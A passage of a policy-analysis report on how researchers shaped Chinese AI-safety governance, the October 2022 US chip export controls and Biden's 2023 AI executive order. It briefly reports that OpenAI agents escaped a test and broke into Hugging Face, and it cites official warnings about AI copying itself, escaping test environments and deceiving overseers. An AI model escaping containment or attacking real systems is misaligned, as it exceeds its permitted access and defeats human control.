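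A simpler explanation is that Beijing wanted a seat at international meetings. Chinese officials had repeatedly complained that other countries might shut China out of making global rules for AI, and by February 2025 ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes. China's association had no testing programme and was launched in Paris with an English website, which is consistent with a government that mainly wanted to attend. Singer and colleagues largely agree, and attribute the official backing mostly to "aspirations for global participation".

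This explanation accounts well for CnAISDA's existence but less well for its subject matter. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. China could have set up a similar body without mentioning it either. Instead, CnAISDA's founding document included catastrophic and existential risks, very probably because Yao, Xue and the others cared about them. The government at least tolerated this, which was easy to do because the document placed no duties on Chinese companies.

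The researchers also have some stake in what they find. Singer convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026) describes Elmgren's trip to China in spring 2026 to press the American case about loss of control over AI. Such contacts probably got the researchers better interviews, but people who promote these exchanges would naturally like to find that the exchanges work.

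### Western essays in Chinese

Foreign warnings about AI also reach Chinese readers outside summits. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources about four Western essays for *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026). All four essays predict superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, within a few years.

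| Essay | Main subject | Chinese sources | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | A state-led American project to stay ahead in AI | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others | A race between the United States and China | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
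| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | The dangers of powerful AI and defences against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the coverage came from technology and finance outlets, WeChat accounts and users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The fellow classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning that they neither endorsed nor criticised the essay. That is a friendly reception for authors who often treat China as a rival or a threat.

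Chinese writers also left out much of what the essays said about China. Competition between the two countries is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, and for Amodei's essay only 18 per cent did. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A leading financial news service translated nearly the whole essay but omitted that paragraph, and another translator changed the party's name to "large state entities". The original essays were freely accessible in China, so the fellow suspects the omissions reflect self-censorship and readers' greater interest in technology than in geopolitics.

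None of this shows influence on officials. The study counted web page views, and nobody knows how many of the readers worked in government or whether any of them changed a policy. The fellow suggests that technology commentators "may have significant influence" on policymakers, and cites Sheehan's research to explain how. In the deepfake case, American research appeared in Chinese newspapers before regulators acted, but Sheehan could not show that it changed the rules. The study was also not fully independent of the work on CnAISDA, because Guest suggested and supervised it.

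Official media were less welcoming in September 2026, when Amodei and other American AI executives called for slower development of the most advanced models. *China Daily* described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the *Global Times* accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China's leaders may well accept a warning about AI while rejecting the foreigner who delivers it, so Chinese scientists who share the concern have an advantage.

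### What Beijing did about frontier risk by late 2026

The CAC began planning for a loss of control over AI before CnAISDA existed. In September 2024 its standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework says a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to NDTV's *Explained*. CnAISDA was formed five months later, so the association can't have been the source of this passage, though its future members could have suggested it.

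A second version followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that it covered the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in more detail and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It was not binding, but the first version had already led to compulsory labels on AI-generated content. Laboratories, universities and companies helped write the second version, so experts had access to its drafters.

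The second framework is evidence against the theory that Beijing discusses these dangers only to impress foreigners. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although a United Nations meeting was due the following week. It had an official English translation, but Sheehan and Singer reasonably conclude that the main audience was Chinese regulators and companies.

In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must now get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by their agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. These measures are much better evidence of the experts' influence than another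 speech would be, because they impose work on Chinese companies trying to catch up with American ones.

At least one leader of the association, Zhou Bowen, was close to this process. Zhou, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, urged a new TC260 standards group at its first meeting on 31 March to anticipate frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. On 4 April TC260 listed agent safety among its priorities for the year. The list came too soon after the speech to have resulted from it, though Zhou may have made the same case privately beforehand.

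In July 2026, Xi spoke at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai for the first time and said that AI should "always remain under human control". *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two different impressions of the event. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". He also saw a maturing network of institutes that could test advanced models. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" still meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of the companies building the models.

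Both impressions can be correct, since the experts may have persuaded leaders and standards committees but not the companies. Triolo himself found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to other developers' models before release. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them by 2025.

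Other evidence points to limited influence. Geopolitechs' analysis of the second framework, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, found that academic debates seemed to have little effect on policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. This ranking is useful evidence because the think tank is part of the official research system and could easily have repeated Xi's language about human control.

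In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, warned about models that get out of test environments and attack real systems, which sounds like a description of that incident. Beijing was also preparing for talks with Washington on AI. Officials therefore had at least two reasons to raise the subject that autumn without prompting from Chinese scientists. The agent policy of May came before both the attack and Xi's speech, so neither can explain it.

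Policy continued in the same direction through the autumn. TC260 issued a third framework in September, according to the headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, and experts circulated draft AI laws. In October the party and cabinet issued guidelines that repeated the Politburo's call for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, but the guidelines were mostly about developing advanced industries, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). On 3 November Premier Li Qiang said that humans must stay in control of intelligent machines, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026).

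Safety experts have probably influenced which dangers Chinese officials plan for, and the agent rules suggest that this influence has begun to affect companies. There is little sign that the experts have slowed AI development, which remains the leadership's higher priority. The mandatory agent standard should be a better test of their influence than any of the speeches. If it requires independent tests for loss of control before a model's release, researchers could use Sheehan's method to trace that clause to the people who first proposed it.

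## The American chip export controls of October 2022

Sheehan's method of tracing a finished rule's clauses back to earlier proposals can also be tried on American regulations. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department cut China off from the fastest chips for artificial intelligence and from many of the machines used to make advanced chips. Researchers at a Georgetown University think tank had been proposing controls on chipmaking since 2020, and by then several of them were working in the White House. This is a very direct link between research and policy, but it is still difficult to say how much difference the research made.

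### What the rule restricted

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required companies to get a licence before sending China the most powerful AI chips or computers containing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports of sensitive goods, issued the rule and said it would normally refuse these licences.

The other half of the rule covered chipmaking. Chip generations are named in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, explained the limits three weeks later at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to CNAS's transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Chinese factories could no longer buy American tools to make processors at 14 nm or below. They could still make older chips, at 28 nm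 and above, for things like washing machines.

Two provisions extended the controls beyond American goods. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, a chip made abroad with American technology or software counted as an American export. A Chinese company could therefore no longer design an advanced AI chip, have it made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and ship it home. Americans also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if the equipment contained nothing American.

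### Why officials prepared it in private

American agencies usually publish a draft rule and collect comments before issuing the final version, but BIS issued the October 2022 controls as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered comments. BIS accepted comments until 12 December, two months after the main restrictions began. It relied on a legal exemption for export controls to skip the usual process. It also avoided a separate procedure for new technologies that would have required public comment, citing the "urgent need" to counter China.

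Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, suggested another reason in an interview, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022). Companies that knew what was coming would have rushed goods to China before the ban. Officials also wanted to hide the scale of the plan from Beijing, according to a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (2026) for which Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials.

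These are good reasons for secrecy, but officials did not move urgently. They had an initial plan by late 2021 and then argued about it for most of a year. Outsiders first learned of the chip restrictions on 1 September 2022, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The government had told the chip designers Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China.

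### The research on chokepoints

The Georgetown think tank was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then led by Jason Matheny. In April 2020, CSET researcher Saif Khan co-wrote a paper on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips, according to the references in CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) developed the idea into detailed options for export controls.

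Khan started from China's subsidies to its chip industry, which came to about $15 billion a year. Most of the early money went to factories and chip designers, and only 8 per cent to toolmakers and materials, so the new factories would need foreign machines. Khan called an input a "chokepoint" if China needed it for advanced chips and could get it only from the United States and its allies. The most important chokepoints were lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The best ones came from the Dutch company ASML.

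If the allies withheld such tools, China would have to keep importing its advanced chips. The allies could then refuse to sell chips to the Chinese military or to companies that helped with repression, and sell to everyone else. The plan called for strict tool controls first, then narrow chip controls.

| Question | Khan's brief, January 2021 | The rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for Chinese-owned chip factories | Presume refusal | Presumes refusal |
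| Foreign-owned factories in China | Could be exempt, on conditions | Case by case |
| Cut-off for processors | Options from 45 to 5 nm; prefers 28 or 16 | 14 nm and below (the same generation as 16) |
| Chips made abroad with American tools | Cover them, but narrowly | Covers the most powerful AI chips and supercomputer parts |
| AI chips for civilian buyers | Broadly allow | Presumes refusal above a performance limit |
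| Allies | Act together or not at all | The United States acted first |

The first three rows match well, but each match has another possible explanation. Factories need different tools below 16 nm because the structure of the transistors changes, which makes 16 nm a natural threshold. It also cost industry less than a threshold of 28 nm would have. Khan estimated that the Chinese market for the affected tools would be worth $1.1 billion in 2021 with a cut-off at 16 nm, compared with $7.5 billion at 28 nm. Anyone who knew these facts might have chosen the same threshold. The foreign companies with factories in China had good reason to ask for the exemption, and Estevez said that BIS had been working with them.

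Khan wrote that by restricting its own toolmakers the United States would put "skin in the game" and so encourage the Netherlands and Japan to restrict theirs. Estevez even used the same phrase to make the same argument, but it is a common expression, and he said he kept hearing it from the allies.

The rule differs most from Khan's research in its treatment of civilian buyers. Khan had warned that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. He considered controls on AI chips specifically, but only for buyers who developed AI for military purposes or in unsafe or unethical ways. The rule also kept ordinary Chinese internet companies from buying these chips. Part of the reason, BIS wrote, was that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell where exports would end up.

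Khan had joined the government by then and helped design the controls. In 2025 he argued that unlimited sales to China of even a weakened version of Nvidia's newest chip would be "tantamount to canceling" the policy. An outsider who compared CSET's main proposal with the rule would count the restriction on civilian buyers as evidence against CSET's influence, even though Khan wrote the proposal and worked on the rule. He may have changed his mind, learned something from classified reports or lost an argument, and the published texts would look the same in each case.

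### From Georgetown to the White House

Matheny became a deputy assistant to President Biden in 2021, working in both the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy, and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, ran the NSC's technology directorate. Khan and Ben Buchanan also joined the administration from CSET. Chris McGuire came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which recommended chip export controls in 2021.

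*Walling Off China*, a 2025 article in the online magazine The Wire China, draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. It reports that the group had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking tools as early as Biden's presidential transition. McGuire and Chhabra led the search for chokepoints and for legal powers to use on them. In the summer of 2021, the NSC's committee of cabinet-level officials approved an internal strategy paper. The group also extended the plan from tools to AI chips.

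The NSC staff believed that AI systems would improve rapidly as developers used more computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. According to the Carnegie study, they had informal contacts with leading AI companies. The Pentagon, State Department and Energy Department took their side. The Treasury was the most vocal opponent. Its officials thought China would catch up anyway, and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI depended on American chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had similar doubts, but BIS had to write and enforce the rule because her department had the legal authority.

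Biden sided with the NSC. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China fired missiles into the surrounding waters. One official said this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Nvidia was also about to start full production of a more powerful chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

Estevez gave a different impression in October 2022, when he called the rule "business as usual at BIS" and part of a review of China that he had announced to Congress in July. The review may well have been real, but someone who relied on his account would have placed the policy's origin in the wrong department and about a year too late.

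The later interviews correct this, but Chivvis and Hsia warn that officials may have exaggerated their own roles. Their study and the magazine article also support each other less than they seem to, because they share sources. McGuire spoke to the magazine, and the study's acknowledgements thank him, Chhabra and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Both pieces appeared after President Trump had begun to loosen the controls, when the people who designed them had reason to defend them.

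Testimony from the skeptics is more persuasive because they had less reason to flatter the NSC staff. A former official at Commerce, which had wanted weaker limits, told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". A senior Treasury official confirmed that the departments had disagreed about where to set the limits.

### Why a hire is hard to score

Most of the usual signs of influence disappear when a researcher becomes an official. Khan did not need to cite his own brief, and BIS justified the rule with an intelligence assessment and its own earlier regulations. Some of the people who planned the rule had also written the research, so they already knew its contents.

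Selection is the more serious problem, because a government that has already decided to restrict chips will look for people who know how to do it. Instructions given during the transition suggest that someone senior wanted tool controls before the new staff had settled in. CSET's publications may have persuaded that person earlier, or the administration may have hired the researchers because it already agreed with them. In the second case, the research helped its authors get jobs but did not change what the government wanted.

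Even then, the hires could have changed the result. Gregory Allen of CSIS called CSET and the national security commission the two most influential outside institutions on this policy. Staff hired from them brought a list of chokepoints and a good idea of which legal powers to use. This is close to what Lindquist meant by policy capacity. They also had to win a long argument against cabinet members. If the head of the NSC's technology directorate had shared the Treasury's view, the rule would probably have been narrower. An equally hawkish director without this background might have fought as hard but would have had to find the chokepoints first.

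### Other sources of the policy

The first Trump administration had created much of the legal basis for the controls. In 2019 it restricted exports to Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, but this had little effect because suppliers argued that goods made abroad were not American exports. In 2020 it closed this gap with a foreign direct product rule for Huawei. Every major chip factory used at least some American tools, as Wolf explained in remarks republished by CSET, so Huawei lost access to almost all advanced chips. The administration also restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China ASML's best machines.

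All this happened before Khan's brief, which used the Huawei case as proof that the method worked. McGuire likewise said that Trump's officials had shown the tools existed. So the researchers had learned from the government before they influenced it. The main change in 2022 was to apply such controls to a whole country rather than to named companies. CSET wanted stricter controls on chipmaking tools, and CNAS also recommended them, including for the tools' components.

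Fears about China's military help explain why officials wanted controls. In the rule, BIS quoted a 2021 intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and the Pentagon worried that Chinese forces were catching up. But the nuclear forecast does not explain why the rule used a 14 nm threshold. Classified assessments may have been more specific. Estevez said he had analysts with the highest clearances, but outsiders cannot read their assessments.

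The plan for the controls was almost a year old when Sullivan gave the speech that looks like their most immediate cause, so the speech announced an existing policy. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, he said it was no longer enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Wolf treated the rule as BIS carrying out Sullivan's instructions.

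Sullivan's doctrine was also more ambitious than some of the earlier advice, such as the national security commission's recommendation to stay at least two generations ahead of China. Officials raised the target because they expected large numbers of older chips to match the computing power of newer ones. This technical argument probably came from, or at least through, the technology staff. If so, the doctrine was partly a result of their influence, and the two are not competing explanations for the controls.

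The United States would very probably have tightened its chip controls on China in these years regardless of who worked at the NSC. The former researchers probably made the controls broader and better designed, and may have caused them to be introduced sooner. The case that CSET's published research influenced the controls is strongest for the restrictions on chipmaking tools and much weaker for the ban on selling AI chips to civilian companies, which Khan had advised against.

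### How the controls have changed

The 2022 chip limit was easy to avoid because it applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Nvidia promptly designed two versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes per second. BIS found that such chips were "nearly comparable" for training AI models (CSIS 2025). In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-speed test and banned both chips.

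Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports by their chip toolmakers. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and added 140 companies to its Entity List. A month later, the Biden administration issued a licensing rule for AI chip sales worldwide. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

Trump has treated the controls more as something to bargain with. In April 2025 his administration restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the Biden rules had allowed, and in July it let shipments resume, according to Semafor's *Debatable* (2025). In August it agreed that Nvidia and AMD could sell such chips to China if they paid the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) likened this to turning the controls into a bargaining chip. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*,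 described the policy on AI chips in June 2026 as a reversal. He attributed it to alarm in Washington over China's own export controls on rare earths, materials that many industries need.

The tool controls, the part of the policy closest to Khan's brief, have so far lasted better than the broad ban on AI chips. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 called for extending them to more components, and in August the administration tightened the rules for equipment going to foreign-owned factories in China.

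In April 2025 Trump fired the NSC's senior director for technology, David Feith, whom he had appointed himself, and later closed the directorate. BIS lost at least 30 per cent of the people who worked on export control policy and licences. A former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Researchers who enter government bring their expertise with them, but the next administration can quickly remove it.

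### Whether the controls worked

The rule's effect on China is still disputed, and is a separate question from CSET's influence on the rule. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, well past the 14 nm limit. SMIC had used an older type of lithography machine and printed each layer in several passes.

Khan had warned in 2021 that denying China only ASML's most advanced machines would still let it reach 7 nm, and he urged the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the older type as well. The United States did not make these older machines and acted before its allies. The Dutch agreed to limit exports of them only in March 2023. The American rule was weakest where it departed from the research, although earlier Dutch limits would not have removed the machines China already owned.

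Smugglers also moved advanced chips into China, some in orders worth more than $100 million. Even so, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, credits the controls on chipmaking equipment with significantly setting back China's AI chipmaking.

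Others think the controls have helped China in the long run. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that Chinese factories are replacing American tools faster because they no longer trust American suppliers. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI chips, much as Treasury officials did inside the government in 2021.

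China's low output in 2025 does not establish what effect the controls had, because advanced chips are extremely hard to make even with free access to foreign tools. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before the rule. To measure the effect, an analyst would need a good estimate of how many chips China would have made without the controls, and the two sides disagree mainly about that number.

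## President Biden's AI order of October 2023

The researchers who designed the chip controls had left their think tanks for government jobs, but the dispute over President Biden's AI order, signed a year later, is mostly about people who were outside the government. The RAND Corporation, a large American research organisation, reportedly sent the White House draft text while a foundation with firm views on AI was funding some of RAND's work.

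Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025. Biden's order covered subjects from privacy to jobs, but the argument about influence concerns section 4, on safety and security, especially its requirement that companies tell the government about their largest AI models.

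### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could, for example, help amateurs make biological weapons, automate hacking or deceive the people overseeing them.

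A company had to report any training it was doing or planning, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and how it protected the training and the weights from theft. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model do harm. Section 4.2 did not let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model.

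Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order also set thresholds that companies could use calculations to check in advance. The thresholds applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own.

| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
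| A cluster of linked computers in one data centre | A capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking |

An operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The first two thresholds are totals for a whole training run and the third is a speed, so dividing one by the other gives a time:

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

A cluster just large enough to require reporting could therefore reach the general threshold in about 12 days, or the biological one in 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so reaching the general threshold would take some weeks. The order contained no explanation of these figures.

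### Where 10^26 came from

No public record shows who chose the numbers. But the idea of a computing threshold was already common among AI policy specialists, and 10^26 had appeared in public at least twice.

Luke Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) on 17 April. He handled AI policy for Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, but wrote in a personal capacity. One of his ideas, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), was to control exports of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as what $1 billion could buy.

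The figure of 10^26 operations appeared in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, where Anderljung and colleagues offered it only as an example. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes their paper as the main existing one proposing such regulation. They liked the simplicity of a threshold, and thought that a developer who could afford so much computing could probably afford to comply. But algorithms improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold would let more dangerous models through. They suggested lowering it over time, but made no definite recommendation and found none of their options fully satisfying.

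The White House also asked the public for ideas that year. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues replied in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* that developers should have to report training runs above a threshold. CNAS (2023) proposed tracking the data centres that could train the most advanced models. The White House therefore received the basic idea through an open consultation, even if it also received it privately.

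On 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order, RAND's Jeff Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that security rules could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) described such models as several times larger than any AI system yet made.

The paper and the testimony both came early enough to have influenced the order, but the matching number is weak evidence that either did. Anyone who wanted to exempt existing models and cover the next generation had few round numbers to choose from. If 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 were equally plausible, a drafter who had read neither source would have had about a one-in-three chance of picking the same number. Even if a drafter who had read either source was certain to copy the figure, the match would raise an initial 50 per cent probability of influence only to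 75 per cent.

The order's legal basis is a more distinctive clue. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report. An unsigned, undated draft called *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, apparently written in spring 2023 judging by its references, proposed using a section of the same law to track AI hardware and perhaps training. It described this as a "novel, though credible" use of the law. But government lawyers could have found the section themselves, because the Commerce Department already used it to survey defence suppliers. It is also not publicly known who wrote the draft or whether the White House saw it.

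The draft also set a licensing threshold of 10^27 "bit operations". If a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, that is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, a little below the order's figure. Like Alstott's, the threshold was meant to fall just beyond the largest models of the day.

There is no comparable public record of where the biological threshold came from. The unsigned draft said that data useful for designing bioweapons needed separate treatment, but gave no number.

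### RAND's part in the drafting

RAND's chief executive was Jason Matheny, the former head of CSET, who had left Biden's White House in June 2022. Alstott had worked with him there. In October 2023, shortly before the order, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants.

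Politico had also obtained an email that Alstott sent on 19 April to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He attached a proposal for licensing advanced AI, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email's contents and explained that the proposal was not yet final.

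The leak is good evidence that a RAND researcher was privately promoting strict rules six months before the order. But he was promoting them to Congress, and the order did not require licences.

The evidence about the order itself comes from a second Politico article, in December 2023. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the article in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND (Alstott's job title) and others there had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

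RAND's spokesperson said it contributed initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND has since said that Matheny personally had no role. These statements are compatible with Politico's account, because a recommendation can be draft text. The disagreement is about how much of that text the White House used, and nobody can check this without the drafts.

Cruz went further and claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The published texts do not support this.

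| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, secure them and check who uses them | Required reports on clusters; planned identity checks only for foreign cloud customers |
| Require good security for models above 10^26 operations | Made companies describe their security, but set no standard |
| Have independent experts assess these models, and hold back unsafe ones | Made companies report test results; gave no power to hold a model back |
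| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing in the reporting section |
| Check the customers of gene synthesis companies | Planned screening of gene synthesis orders, tied to federal research funding |
| Screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Covered by the same plan |

The order covered most of Alstott's subjects but usually did less than he wanted, and it left out his most demanding proposal, to hold back unsafe models. RAND's drafts could still have had a substantial effect, because a president cannot create a licensing system without legal authority. The White House might have accepted RAND's whole argument and still been able to require only reports.

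RAND very probably influenced some of section 4, since even by its own modest account it gave recommendations to the people writing the order. The White House would probably have adopted some reporting rule anyway, because several groups had proposed one and officials already worked with former CSET researchers. RAND more likely shaped the details and saved the drafters time.

It is harder to show that Open Philanthropy's money changed what RAND recommended. RAND told Politico that it has strict rules against funders influencing its analysis and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. The foundation may have chosen people who already agreed with it, as the administration may have done when it hired from CSET. Even then, the grants could have paid for more work on one set of dangers than RAND would otherwise have done.

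### What the released documents add

Americans can ask federal agencies for unpublished records under the Freedom of Information Act. Two weeks after Biden signed the order, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023) announced requests for records about the order's use of emergency powers.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) described records obtained in this way. They concern Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny hired from CSET to help the White House with AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profit groups. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly.

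Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's money, but the repayments meant that taxpayers covered Buchanan's time in government. This weakens the suggestion that a donor was paying a White House official.

The newspaper also inferred from the records that Buchanan's work on chip controls was linked to Anthropic, because Moskovitz had invested in the company in 2021 and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep the controls. This shows that Buchanan and Anthropic wanted the same policy, but not that either got the idea from the other. The newspaper acknowledged in the same article that donors often support people who already agree with them.

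Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied" with legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He noted that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. None of the records the newspaper describes shows who drafted section 4 or chose the 10^26 threshold. Matheny left the White House 16 months before Biden signed the order, so records of his hiring decisions were unlikely to show this.

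Cruz had tried another approach in July 2024. The White House had said that agencies completed more than 100 actions under the order, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he argued that agencies "would have had to" bring in outside staff to do this much, and he asked four of them about it. The question was reasonable, but these numbers don't show who did the work. His question also concerns how agencies carried out the order, and outside staff who arrived after October 2023 could not have drafted it.

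Information requests are slow, and requesters often have to sue. In August 2026, Protect Democracy requested the Trump administration's new framework for reviewing AI models and asked for an answer within 20 working days (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). It sued four agencies in September (*Complaint*, 2026).

The drafts of Biden's order may be even harder to get. A separate law covers the records of a president's closest staff, and the public cannot request Biden's until January 2030, five years after he left office. He could restrict confidential advice for up to 12 years. Until the records open, anyone studying the order has to depend on leaks and on what agencies or Congress release, which provide some kinds of evidence more readily than others. Personnel files, for example, are easy to request and useful for stories about conflicts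 of interest, but they reveal little about why officials preferred one clause to another.

### The Horizon fellowships

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside government. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were at work, according to Politico. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

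In Lindquist's terms, the fellowships are an investment in policy capacity. A think tank's report supports particular recommendations, whereas a fellow can help an office judge many reports, including those from lobbyists. Both supporters and critics told Politico that Washington had too few staff who understood technology. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower them. He hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Other groups, such as TechCongress, fund similar placements.

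Critics objected that experts bring their own priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on distant catastrophes would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote an earlier White House document on AI rights, complained that the influence was "all kind of hidden". A government watchdog group thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder had an interest. Horizon lists its fellows online, so their placements were not secret, but a senator or voter would have had to look further to learn who financed Horizon.

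Zwetsloot said Horizon had no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. The senators' offices that replied said senators or senior staff made the decisions.

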